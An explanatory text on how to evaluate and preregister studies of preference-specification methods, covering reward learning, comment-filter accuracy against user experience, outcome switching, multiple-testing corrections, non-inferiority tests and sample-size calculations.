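When researchers assign the reward, they can score either the learned weights or the behaviour those weights produce, and the two scores can rank methods differently. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that different weights can give the same reward, and different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a weight has no effect on a robot's choice if its feature has the same value in every available option.

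Suppose a delivery robot's true weights are −1 for distance, −2 for asphalt and −2 for grass. In one neighbourhood, it can choose among the three routes from the earlier delivery example, whose distances and asphalt lengths, in hundreds of metres, are (5, 3), (8, 1) and (12, 0). None crosses grass, and the middle route is best. In a second neighbourhood, it can take a 600-metre route with 400 metres on grass or a 900-metre paved route with no asphalt. The paved route is better.

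| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (distance, asphalt, grass) | −1, −1.4, −2 | −1, −2, 0 |
| Cosine with true weights | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Regret without grass | 1 | 0 |
| Regret with grass | 0 | 5 |

Method A has nearly the right weights but takes the wrong route in the first neighbourhood. Method B has learned nothing about grass. It takes the right route in the first neighbourhood because grass makes no difference there, but it sends the robot across the lawn in the second.

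Weight accuracy can penalize an error that has no effect, and regret can miss one that will matter later. *Do We Use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2022) reviewed the measures for reward learning and found that both main classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is.

Another option is to compare how the true and learned rewards rank many kinds of behaviour. The coefficient tested by Muslimani and colleagues can distinguish two rewards that select the same best behaviour but rank the alternatives differently. Under suitable conditions, rescaling a reward doesn't change the coefficient. Calculating it requires only a person's ranking, not the true weights, but any inconsistency in that ranking will affect the result. Researchers can instead calculate how probable a person's held-out choices are under the learned reward. This also requires no true weights, but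 *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that the result is harder to interpret than a direct measure of behaviour.

### When errors favour one method

Researchers who compare methods can reasonably argue that they don't need a perfect record. If errors in the record are equally likely to hurt every method, the better method should still come out ahead. Let p be the share of test choices that reflect the person's real preference, and q the share on which the system predicts that preference. If the two kinds of error are unrelated,

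expected match rate = ½ + (2p − 1)(q − ½).

When p is 0.85, systems that are right 90% and 80% of the time have expected match rates of 78% and 71%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, so researchers need more data to detect it, but their ranking stays the same.

Random errors in training data can also do little harm. Wu trained models on about 160,000 comparisons. Reversing 10% of them at random reduced accuracy on an unaltered test set by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5. But reversing the closest 30% of comparisons left the models with almost no useful signal, probably because those errors followed a pattern that a model could learn.

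The argument for fairness fails when a method reproduces the errors in the test. For example, the creator might accidentally favour the wrong comment in 15 of 100 test comparisons, usually because it is longer. A prompt-based system that predicts her real preference 80 times, with mistakes unrelated to hers, would match about 71 of her recorded choices. A system trained on her earlier comparisons might predict her real preference only 75 times but share 12 of her mistakes. It would match 84 recorded choices and appear much better.

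An experiment on chatbots shows how much the format of a test can matter. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one scoring model on ratings of single answers and another on choices between pairs. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference system. The table shows how many percentage points each scoring model added to the chatbot's win rate:

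| How people judged the answers | Model trained on ratings | Model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings of single answers | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The model trained on choices had a clear lead only when people judged by choosing. The other model's small lead in the second row could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show a full reversal. Still, a researcher who had collected only choices would have reported a winner that the ratings did not support.

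Neither comparing pairs nor rating items one at a time is automatically closer to the truth. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that five experts agreed more about paintings when they compared them in pairs than when they rated each one, especially on subjective qualities. But people can agree because they all notice the same superficial difference, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* argues that comparisons exaggerate unimportant differences in tone and style.

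The learning algorithm can also make a method score lower than it should. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult to give. The algorithm learned better from them when the researchers first estimated how inconsistent people's demonstrations were, but this step made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A study that used the default setting for both would have underrated demonstrations. Merker and colleagues' result for explanations likewise depended on how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations.

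The comment study tested filters against labels, which should have favoured the filters built from labels. Prompts still had the higher F1, so this bias can't explain their lead. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang is more ambiguous because it tested agents against choices. The agent that learned from choices had a larger lead among inconsistent choosers, and it may have been copying inconsistencies that they would want to correct. Researchers could show people their conflicting choices and ask if they wanted to revise any. If the revised choices fitted their written prompts better, the original match rate would have underrated the prompts.

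## Which measure should a preregistration make primary?

A preregistration should make primary the measure that matches the study's main claim. The primary outcome should be an objective measure, such as match rate, if the claim is that one specification method captures people's wishes better than another, and a rating if the claim is that people feel more in control. Researchers need to choose it before they see any results, because in a study with many measures, almost every method can score best on at least one.

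Depending on which method it preferred, a team running the comment study could have truthfully reported that prompts had the highest F1, that labels were the least demanding, or that rules were significantly more precise than labels. Each report would lead readers to choose a different method.

If two methods are equally good on five unrelated measures, a team that tests all five at the usual 5% level will still find at least one significant difference by chance about 23% of the time.

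### How often researchers change their outcomes

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those in the plan. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, researchers may drop a primary outcome, add a new one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one, or change when they measure the primary outcome. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where public trial registries have existed since 2000.

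In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. They compared each of the 67 trial reports with the plan dated before the trial began. The plans named 97 primary outcomes. The reports presented 76% of these as primary and another 4% as non-primary, and left out the rest. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring that these were not in the plans. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy.

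All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that tells authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. One journal suggested that switching was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. But readers can't judge that without knowing what the researchers originally planned.

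The project did not examine why researchers had switched. Goldacre and colleagues describe a 2015 review that found eight studies of whether switching helped researchers report significant results. Switching did so in about half of the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, because they often couldn't see the results researchers had left out.

A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), combined audits of more than 6,000 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that between 29% and 37% had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many audits did not record whether the authors had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies were harmless. The audits also varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate from 10% to 68%.

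Researchers can change what a study appears to show by changing when they measure the primary outcome, even if they don't promote a secondary one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. In 32 of these, researchers had measured the primary outcome at a different time, and in 13 they had promoted a secondary outcome. A team comparing comment filters could similarly change the timing by reporting F1 after 5 minutes when it had preregistered 15.

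Psychologists also depart from their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. According to *The Uptake of Preregistration*, more than two-thirds of preregistered sports science studies contained a hypothesis missing from the plan.

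Few researchers in human–computer interaction preregister. Pang, Reinecke and Just (2022), in *Apéritif*, searched four years of papers from CHI, the field's main conference, and found working links to preregistrations in only 32 of 2,874. Those papers linked to 47 preregistrations, of which 45 differed from the paper in some way. Of the 31 papers with differences, only three disclosed them all. Papers that link to their preregistrations may follow them more closely than papers that leave the link out. One researcher told Pang and colleagues about omitting the link from a submission because the plan had changed.

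These counts cover any departure from the plan, not only outcome switching. One team, for example, planned to recruit 120 people and recruited 50. Other examples do concern outcomes. One paper reported on five hypotheses that were not in its preregistration. Another team preregistered "user perception" as a variable without saying how they would measure it, so they could have chosen among several ratings later.

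Pang and colleagues list the questions in the two most common preregistration templates, from AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework. Both templates ask researchers which variables they will measure, but neither asks for a ranking. A team could list F1, accuracy, workload and satisfaction, answer every question honestly and still choose its main measure after seeing the results. Researchers therefore have to label their measures "primary" and "secondary" themselves.

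Researchers can still change the ranking after they fix it. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and say researchers may depart from it if they report and justify the change. Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study when they added two outcomes at the end and told readers these were new.

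### The claim chooses the outcome

A team can find its primary outcome by writing down the main claim it hopes to publish and asking which result would make it false. "People build more faithful filters with prompts" would be false if prompts had a lower match rate, but could still be true if people disliked writing them.

| Claim | Primary outcome | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| It captures people's preferences more accurately | Match rate or reward recovery | High trust or satisfaction |
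| People feel more in control | A validated rating of perceived control | A system that follows instructions better |
| It gives people more control | The control score from a requested-change test | A high rating of perceived control |
| People will adopt it | Observed use | A favourite chosen in the laboratory |
| It is better overall | Accuracy and experience as co-primary outcomes, or in a fixed order | Success on only one of them |

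For claims about accuracy, match rate suits studies where people express their own preferences. Reward recovery requires a known reward to compare with, so it suits studies where the researchers assign one.

Adoption is the hardest of these claims to test in a short experiment. Participants in the comment study ranked the methods for use in real life after using each for only 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people often keep an application's default settings even when they see the benefits of changing them. A creator might therefore say she would use a filter but then never set one up.

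Observed use also needs a definition. A filter might still be running after a month because its creator values it or because she has forgotten it. Researchers could switch every filter off after four weeks and count how many creators turn theirs back on.

Researchers test the outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. A team might test match rate first, then test satisfaction only if prompts win on match rate. A high satisfaction score would not make up for a failure on match rate.

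### The case for putting accuracy first

The main argument for accuracy is that people often can't see a system's errors. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment did not reliably pick the agent that predicted them better, and a creator never finds out about most of the friendly comments her filter removes. If ratings were the primary measure, a method could score higher because its mistakes were harder to notice.

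Ratings also come only from the person who uses the system. If a filter deletes a viewer's harmless question, the viewer has a reason to complain but doesn't fill in the questionnaire. An accuracy score counts that deletion as an error if the creator would have wanted to keep the question.

These arguments show that ratings can't replace accuracy, but not that accuracy always matters more. In the lottery experiment, the agent that learned from choices was more accurate by 3.4 percentage points, or about one decision in 30. Someone could reasonably give up that much accuracy for a method they found easier. A plan that makes accuracy primary should therefore state the smallest difference that would matter, so that a trivial difference doesn't count as a win just because it is statistically significant.

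Laboratory accuracy also depends on people doing work that they might abandon at home. Suppose 30% of creators finish setting up method A, and their filters agree with them about 80% of comments. With method B, 80% finish, and their filters agree with them about 75% of comments. Creators who give up keep every comment, which matches their wishes 65% of the time. The average agreement across all creators is then

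method A: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 65% = 69.5%

method B: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 65% = 73%.

Method A works better for creators who finish, but method B works better for creators as a whole. Clinical researchers face the same problem when patients stop taking a drug, and they usually analyse all patients in their assigned groups, including those who stopped. A filter study could do the same by letting participants give up and scoring whatever they ended up with.

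Accuracy is a suitable primary measure for claims about what a system has learned, especially if the system will act unsupervised or affect other people. The main risk is that the ground truth is wrong, so researchers should state in the preregistration how they will check it, for instance by asking people to relabel some of the test comments.

### The case for putting experience first

One practical argument for making experience primary is that an accurate method is useless to people who won't put up with it. Wang and colleagues point out that most people use social media in short sessions and have limited attention for demanding tasks. But researchers can measure this problem directly, as in the example above, by recording who finishes and scoring the results for everyone. A workload rating from people paid to sit through the whole session is a weaker guide to who would give up.

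The argument from autonomy is harder to answer with a better performance score. A creator has the right to decide how to run her own page, even if her way produces more mistakes. One participant preferred rules because they were transparent. A researcher who told this participant that prompts were better because of their F1 would be putting their own priorities above the participant's.

However, respect for autonomy is a reason to measure how much control people actually have, and to count the choices they make once they know what each method does. It does not make satisfaction the right primary outcome. Someone who enjoys moving a slider that does nothing has no more power over her feed than before, and someone who picks a filter without knowing that it deletes a fifth of her fans' comments has not agreed to lose them.

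A preregistration could make participants' informed choice of filter the primary measure. After building a filter with each method, participants would see examples of each filter's mistakes and the average number it makes per 100 comments. They would then choose which filter to install on their own page. This choice has consequences, unlike a ranking in a questionnaire, and it lets people decide for themselves how much accuracy to trade for less effort or more transparency.

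Even an informed choice settles only what is good for the person choosing. A robot's owner may prefer a quick way of teaching it, but that doesn't help a visitor if the robot then carries hot coffee too close to them.

Subjective experience is a suitable primary measure for claims about comfort, effort or perceived control, and for personal tools whose mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. The risk is that a system can get high ratings just for seeming good, as when people believe an AI improved their performance although no AI was involved.

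### The case for requiring both

If a team claims that prompts are better overall than labels, it seems fair to require that prompts produce better filters and give people a better experience. Suppose the preregistration required prompts to have a higher F1 and a lower workload than labels. In the comment study, prompts would have met the first requirement but not the second. The claim would rightly have failed, because neither method was better in every respect.

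Many practical decisions don't require a win on both measures, since a creator may not mind if an accurate method is slightly more tiring. The team could instead require prompts to have a higher F1 and a non-inferior workload, meaning one that exceeds the workload of labels by no more than a fixed margin. A method that really added 8 points out of 100 should fail with a margin of 5, but could pass with a margin of 12 if the study was large enough. The team therefore has to decide how much extra effort a better filter is worth before it knows how much effort prompts require.

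Requiring a method to succeed on two co-primary outcomes also makes a good method more likely to fail. The demonstration study by Merker and colleagues had only 12 participants, enough to detect a small gain in reward but not to establish a modest preference. If the study had required both results, explanations would have failed even if most potential users preferred them. Researchers should make two outcomes co-primary only if they can recruit enough people for the noisier one.

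Testing the measures in a fixed order is less strict. If the accuracy test comes first and passes, the team can claim better accuracy even if the test of experience then fails, but it can't claim that the method is better overall. The order also has to reflect what matters most, so a team shouldn't put satisfaction first just because that test is easier to pass.

### What three studies would have had to write down

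Ellis and Huang came closest to having one claim and one primary outcome. They asked whether past choices or written prompts convey preferences better, and match rate fits that question. Their results on delegation and beliefs qualify the answer but could not have overturned it.

Even a simple outcome like this depends on several other decisions, including the choice of language model. When Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude, the main result was similar, but prompts written by the model no longer outperformed those people wrote themselves. When the models received both a person's choices and a prompt, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A plan should therefore name the model and version used for the main result and treat any others as checks.

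Removing the six people with uninformative prompts probably raised the prompt-based agent's average match rate, and so worked against the paper's main finding. The same exclusion would look suspicious in a study that found prompts better. A preregistration can avoid this doubt by defining an uninformative prompt in advance and having someone who hasn't seen the match rates apply the definition.

Merker and colleagues did not adjust their statistical tests for having three primary outcomes, because each outcome tested a separate hypothesis. This is reasonable as long as they make three separate claims. They reported that the data supported only the hypothesis about reward, and they limited their conclusion about explanations to reward.

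It would have been misleading to claim that explanations were better whenever any one of the three outcomes favoured them, and a preregistration would have had to rule this out. It would also have had to specify how the algorithm should weight the demonstrations, because the advantage of explanations was no longer significant when all three conditions used the same weighting. A team that left this open could choose the weighting that favoured its method without changing the primary outcome.

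Wang and colleagues based their sample size on precision but focused on F1 in their results. Their paper doesn't mention a preregistration, so readers can't tell when they settled on F1. The choice matters because prompts beat both other methods on F1 and recall but neither on accuracy or precision.

Unbalanced labels are a good reason to prefer F1 to accuracy, and the researchers could have planned for them. They selected comments so that an automatic tool would rate nearly half as toxic, but participants wanted only 35% removed. Because participants labelled their test comments first, the researchers could have checked the balance before scoring any filter. A plan might have based the choice of measure on the labels, and not on the filters' scores, with a rule such as: "We will use accuracy if participants remove between 45% and 55% of test comments on average, and F1 otherwise."

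The plan would also have had to specify when to measure and how to score unusual filters. A filter that removes nothing has undefined precision, because there are no removed comments to judge. Leaving such filters out would inflate the average F1 of a method that often produces them, whereas giving them an F1 of zero would not.

### What carries over from clinical trials

Clinical researchers have worked out how much detail a plan needs. The 2025 editions of CONSORT and of SPIRIT, the matching guideline for trial protocols, ask for four details about each primary and secondary outcome. A filter study could specify its primary outcome like this:

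| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement variable | F1, scored against the creator's own labels for 200 new comments |
| Analysis metric | Each creator's F1 with prompts minus her F1 with labels |
| Method of aggregation | The mean of these differences |
| Time point | After 15 minutes of building each filter |

If a plan leaves out any of these details, researchers can change the result without changing the outcome's name. For example, they could report the median instead of the mean, or the score from when the filter performed best.

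The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also distinguishes, in its 2022 guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, between trials that must succeed on every primary outcome and trials that need to succeed on only one. Only the second kind gives a treatment extra chances to succeed by luck, so researchers have to make its tests stricter. The same distinction applies to comparisons of specification methods.

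The FDA's 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes accepts patients' own reports as evidence and advises using them for things patients know best, such as pain. By the same reasoning, a rating can be the primary outcome for perceived control or effort, which participants know best. A rating would be a poor primary outcome for accuracy, which participants often misjudge. The guidance also calls for evidence that a questionnaire measures what the claim is about, and few studies of specification methods provide this.

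Blinding carries over less well from clinical trials. In many drug trials, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, which protects their ratings from their expectations. Researchers can hide which method produced a finished filter, for example by showing participants filters that were built earlier and given neutral names. But they can't hide from someone specifying a filter that she is writing a prompt, so her ratings of the process remain open to her expectations about AI.

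Many clinical trials have a primary outcome, such as survival, that needs little interpretation. Match rate is harder to interpret because it depends on choices that people may later regret or make differently on another day. A team that copies the format of a trial protocol may still be testing its method against a poor record of what people want.

One creator can filter comments with labels while another uses prompts, whereas a drug regulator usually has to make one decision for everyone with a certain condition. Researchers may therefore learn more from asking who does better with which method than from declaring a single winner. A claim about who does better with which method is a separate claim, and it would need its own primary outcome and a larger sample.

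Besançon and colleagues recommend preregistration for controlled experiments but doubt its value for design work, in which researchers keep revising what they build. Wang and colleagues used pilot studies to improve their three systems and experimental procedure before the main experiment. A team could explore freely during piloting, then preregister its primary outcome before comparing the finished systems.

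Good guidelines have also not been enough in medicine, since all five journals in the project by Goldacre and colleagues had endorsed CONSORT. Sending reviewers information about a study's registration may not help much either. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial in which this had no detectable effect on discrepancies. Besançon and colleagues recommend that journals accept registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before researchers collect the data. Reviewers could then question the choice of F1 over accuracy before anyone knew which measure would favour prompts.

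### Why a combined score hides the conflict

A team that can't decide between accuracy and experience may be tempted to average them. The result is a composite outcome, a single score made from several measures. In this invented example, both measures run from 0 to 100:

| | Labels | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| F1 × 100 | 55 | 70 |
| Satisfaction | 75 | 60 |
| Average | 65 | 65 |

Prompts produce much better filters, but people like them much less, so averaging the two measures makes it look as if the choice of method doesn't matter. A designer who saw the measures separately might try to make prompts less tiring to write, but one who saw only the average would have no reason to.

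The tie also depends on giving the measures equal weight. If F1 counts for 60% of the score, prompts win by 66 to 63. If it counts for 40%, labels win by 67 to 64. The researchers' choice of weights therefore decides the winner, even though the data are the same. Preregistering the weights would stop the team from adjusting them afterwards, but it would not show that the weights are right.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid choosing weights by dividing each difference by the measure's standard deviation, which is roughly how far people's scores lie from the average. The division still sets weights, but less visibly. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for F1 and 10 for satisfaction. Prompts then lead by 15/20 = 0.75 on F1, and labels lead by 15/10 = 1.5 on satisfaction, so labels have the higher average. Each point of satisfaction counts for twice as much as a point of F1 only because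 people's satisfaction ratings varied less.

A composite also lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on the other. If a placebo slider raised satisfaction by 15 points, it would cancel out a 15-point fall in F1. A team could therefore improve its primary outcome while making the filter worse, as long as it made the controls enjoyable enough.

Medical researchers have better reasons to use composites. A trial of a heart drug may count deaths, heart attacks and strokes together, because each is too rare to study alone and patients want to avoid them all. The FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints warns that the result is harder to interpret if the parts differ greatly in importance. Accuracy and satisfaction are not rare events, so combining them solves no comparable problem, and it loses information because the two can easily favour different methods.

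Familiar scores such as F1 and overall workload are also composites and can have the same weakness. Researchers who make one primary should also report its parts.

Researchers can justify combining accuracy and experience into one measure if participants set the weights. They could ask each creator before the experiment how many minutes of work she would accept to avoid one mistaken decision a day. Suppose she says two minutes, and prompts take her ten minutes longer than labels but prevent eight more mistakes a day. Avoiding those mistakes is worth 16 minutes of work to her, so prompts have a net benefit of six minutes. The plan could make this net benefit the primary outcome and list time and mistakes separately as secondary outcomes.

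## How is the ranking turned into tests and sample sizes?

A team that has ranked its outcomes still has to decide how to test them and how many people to recruit. Every extra test gives it another chance to find a difference that isn't real. If two methods are equally good on k independent outcomes and the team tests each outcome at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

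If a team tests five outcomes at the 5% level and none truly differs, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Some of those errors would favour labels and some would favour prompts. Each test has a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring prompts, so a team that hopes to recommend prompts has about a 12% chance of at least one such result. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same calculation to drugs and gives a risk of about 7% for three outcomes and 22% for ten. The risk is smaller when outcomes are correlated, as satisfaction and trust probably are, and larger if the team also tests each outcome at several points in time.

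### Three procedures, one set of results

Suppose a team compares prompts against labels on five outcomes, and prompts do better on average on all five. The p-values below are invented, and the last two columns show which claims the team could make under two common procedures.

| Outcome | p-value | Holm's correction | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.012 | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 0.030 | No | Yes |
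| Perceived control | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | 0.200 | No | No |
| Tested understanding | 0.015 | Yes | Not tested |

To apply Holm's correction, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that becomes gradually easier to meet:

1. Perceived control: 0.004 is below 0.05/5 = 0.010, so it passes.
2. F1: 0.012 is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so it passes.
3. Tested understanding: 0.015 is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so it passes.
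4. Satisfaction: 0.030 is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so it fails and the team stops.

The team can't make a claim about trust either, because testing stops before reaching it. The older Bonferroni correction uses the strictest threshold, 0.010, for every outcome and would have allowed only the claim about perceived control.

Holm's thresholds loosen with each claim, but the chance of making any false claim stays at or below 5%. Suppose the methods are truly equal on m of the five outcomes. Just before its first false claim, the team still has all m of these outcomes left to test, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m outcomes has a p-value that low is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%.

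Fixed-sequence testing tests outcomes in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. If that order is the table's, F1, satisfaction and perceived control pass. Trust fails, so the team can't claim an improvement in tested understanding, even though the p-value for tested understanding is 0.015. The team doesn't need stricter thresholds because making any false claim requires passing the test on the first outcome where the methods are really equal, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if the p-value for F1 had been 0.06, the team couldn't have claimed an improvement on any outcome.

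Gatekeeping extends this idea to groups of outcomes. The team might test its secondary outcomes only if the primary outcome passes its test, then apply Holm's correction to the secondary ones.

If F1 and satisfaction are co-primary, the joint claim succeeds without correction because their p-values, 0.012 and 0.030, are both below 0.05. Adding trust as a third co-primary measure would make the joint claim fail.

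So with the same data, two of the procedures support a claim about satisfaction but not one about tested understanding, while Holm's correction supports the second claim but not the first. A team that chose its procedure after seeing the p-values could pick whichever one supported the claim it wanted.

### Do separate hypotheses need a correction?

Merker and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons among three kinds of request within each outcome. They did not correct across their three primary outcomes because these addressed distinct hypotheses. Statisticians and psychologists disagree about whether that reason justifies omitting the correction.

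Rubin (2021), a psychologist, would accept it. He argues that researchers who aren't testing a joint hypothesis needn't worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) explains the distinction in more detail. If a team will announce that prompts are better whenever at least one of three tests is significant, it has three chances to be wrong about a single claim, so the risk of error rises from 5% to 14%. If it makes three separate claims, each based on one test, the risk for each claim stays at 5% however many other tests the team runs. Correcting these tests would make real differences harder to detect for no benefit.

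Goeman (2022), in a published review of Rubin's argument, replies that Rubin has misunderstood what the correction protects against. The correction is meant to limit the chance that a study makes any false claim, whether or not some of its other claims are true. In Goeman's example, a study tests 20 colours of jelly bean to see if they cause acne. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false claim is 64% if no colour causes acne, and still 60% if two of them do. Likewise, if prompts really improve a filter's F1 but make no difference to four other independent outcomes, a team that tests all five without correction has about a 19% chance of a false claim.

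Goeman also finds a logical problem in Rubin's rule. A researcher could claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but would need a correction to claim that at least one colour does. The second claim follows from the first, so it shouldn't need stronger evidence.

Rubin and Goeman agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which error rate matters. Someone who wants to know only whether explanations improve a robot's reward can reasonably look at that test alone. But researchers tend to put their significant results in the abstract, so its readers often see a selection of the tests. Goeman says uncorrected tests would be defensible in the jelly bean study only if the researchers presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis. Few papers that recommend a specification method do that, so a correction is safer.

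The dispute doesn't affect Merker and colleagues' main finding. Their p-value for reward was below 0.001, well under the strictest Holm threshold for three outcomes (about 0.017). The dispute would have mattered if the p-value had been 0.03. A team can avoid most of the problem by naming one primary outcome and testing the others only if that result is significant.

### Not appreciably less satisfying

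A team may want to claim that prompts are more accurate than labels and not appreciably less satisfying. A non-significant difference in satisfaction can't establish the second part, a caution the FDA also gives for drug trials.

The team needs a non-inferiority test, which can show that any loss of satisfaction is smaller than the margin. According to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), drug companies usually run non-inferiority trials because they can't run superiority trials. A filter team would run one because it is willing to trade a little satisfaction for better filters.

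Suppose the margin is 0.5 points on a seven-point satisfaction scale. The team calculates each person's rating of prompts minus their rating of labels, then tests whether the average difference is above −0.5:

t = (average difference + 0.5) / (s/√n).

Here, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of people. At the one-sided 2.5% level, the test passes if the entire 95% confidence interval lies above −0.5. The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

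Three invented results, all with a standard deviation of 1.5, show how this differs from an ordinary test:

| People | Average difference | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.80 | −1.75 to 0.15 | No | No |
| 95 | −0.10 | −0.41 to 0.21 | No | Yes |
| 200 | −0.25 | −0.46 to −0.04 | Yes | Yes |

In the smallest study, people found prompts much less satisfying on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team that treated this as evidence of equal satisfaction would benefit from recruiting too few people. In the largest study, prompts were significantly less satisfying, but the team can be confident that the loss in satisfaction was smaller than the margin.

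The team would see an average loss of 0.5 points if half the participants rated prompts one point lower and the other half rated both methods the same. The preregistration has to explain why a loss of that size would be acceptable. The test described below would need 26 people with a margin of one point, but about 380 with a margin of a quarter of a point.

### How many people?

Power is the chance that a test succeeds if the team's assumptions about the true difference are correct. For 90% power in a study where each person uses both methods, the approximate number of people is

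n = [(1.96 + 1.28) × s/Δ]².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level (5% two-sided or 2.5% one-sided) and the 1.28 from the power. Δ is the distance between the true difference the team expects and the value the test has to rule out.

For F1, the test has to rule out a difference of zero. Suppose the team expects prompts to improve F1 by 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between people's differences. This is less than the lead of 0.141 in the comment study, but the team has decided that it would still be worth having. The standardized difference is 0.09/0.20 = 0.45, so

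n = (3.24/0.45)² ≈ 52.

For satisfaction, the team expects no true difference and has to rule out a loss of 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5,

n = (3.24 × 1.5/0.5)² ≈ 95.

The formula assumes that the standard deviations are known, but the team has to estimate them from the data. Each test therefore needs about two more people, which brings the numbers to 54 for F1 and 97 for satisfaction. Both tests use data from the same people, so the study needs 97.

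The standard deviation of 1.5 for satisfaction is also an assumption. It would be correct if ratings of each method had a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If it were 1.8, the team would need 139 people. A pilot study can help the team check the standard deviation, and averaging several questions may reduce it.

Having everyone use both methods greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If one group used prompts and another used labels, the satisfaction test would need about 190 people in each group, because differences in how generously people rate things would no longer cancel out.

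The riskiest assumption is that people will find the methods equally satisfying, given how tiring participants in the comment study found prompts. If prompts are 0.1 points less satisfying, the team needs 150 people for 90% power. If they are 0.2 points less satisfying, which is still well within the margin, the team needs 265, and a test with only 97 people would pass about half the time. A team that expects a small loss should include it when calculating the sample size.

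### The power of both tests together

To make its whole claim, the team has to pass both tests, so it needs to know their joint power. If the results of the two tests are unrelated, joint power is the power of one multiplied by the power of the other. Two tests with 90% power each would both succeed only 81% of the time. The table applies this to the filter study, with the original assumptions:

| People | F1 test | Satisfaction test | Both |
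|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| 37 | 76% | 50% | 38% |
| 54 | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| 97 | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 90% |

A team that calculated its sample size for F1 alone would recruit 54 people and have a 61% chance of establishing the whole claim. With 37 people, as in the comment study, the chance would be 38%. With 100 people, the F1 test is almost certain to pass, so the chance of establishing the whole claim is nearly the same as the power of the satisfaction test.

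The results may be related, because people who build a better filter may also be more satisfied with it. Joint power would then be somewhat higher than the table shows. However the results are related, joint power can't exceed the power of the weaker test or fall below the sum of the two powers minus 100%. It is therefore between 57% and 67% for 54 people and between 90% and 91% for 100 people, so with 100 people the team doesn't need to know how closely the results are related.

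With 100 people, an average F1 gain of only 0.04 would be statistically significant. If the team considers a gain that small trivial, it can test whether the gain exceeds a chosen minimum, rather than zero, as the FDA says researchers may do in some vaccine trials. With a minimum of 0.03 and a true gain of 0.09, the team would need about 119 people, and this test would then determine the sample size.

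### A preregistration for prompts against labels

The plan below makes F1 primary and tests satisfaction second.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | People build more accurate comment filters with prompts than with labels, and do not find prompts appreciably less satisfying |
| Design | Each participant spends 15 minutes building a filter with each method. Half start with prompts and half with labels |
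| Primary outcome | F1 on 200 comments that the participant labels before building either filter. We average each person's F1 with prompts minus their F1 with labels, and use a paired t-test at the two-sided 5% level |
| Second outcome | Satisfaction, the average of four items rated from 1 to 7. Prompts are non-inferior if the 95% interval for the average difference lies entirely above −0.5. We test this only if F1 is significantly higher with prompts |
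| Secondary outcomes | Perceived control, trust, perceived understanding and tested understanding. We test these with Holm's correction, and only if both earlier tests pass |
| Sample | 112 recruits, to leave about 100 after exclusions. We analyse the results once, after the last person finishes |
| Exclusions | People whose software fails, and people who leave before they have started both methods |
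| Check on the labels | Participants relabel 40 of the test comments at the end, so that we can estimate how consistent they are |
| Systems | The exact version of the language model, the instructions we add to each prompt, and the classifier that learns from labels |

The allowance for exclusions is based on the lottery experiment, in which Ellis and Huang excluded about 10% of those who finished.

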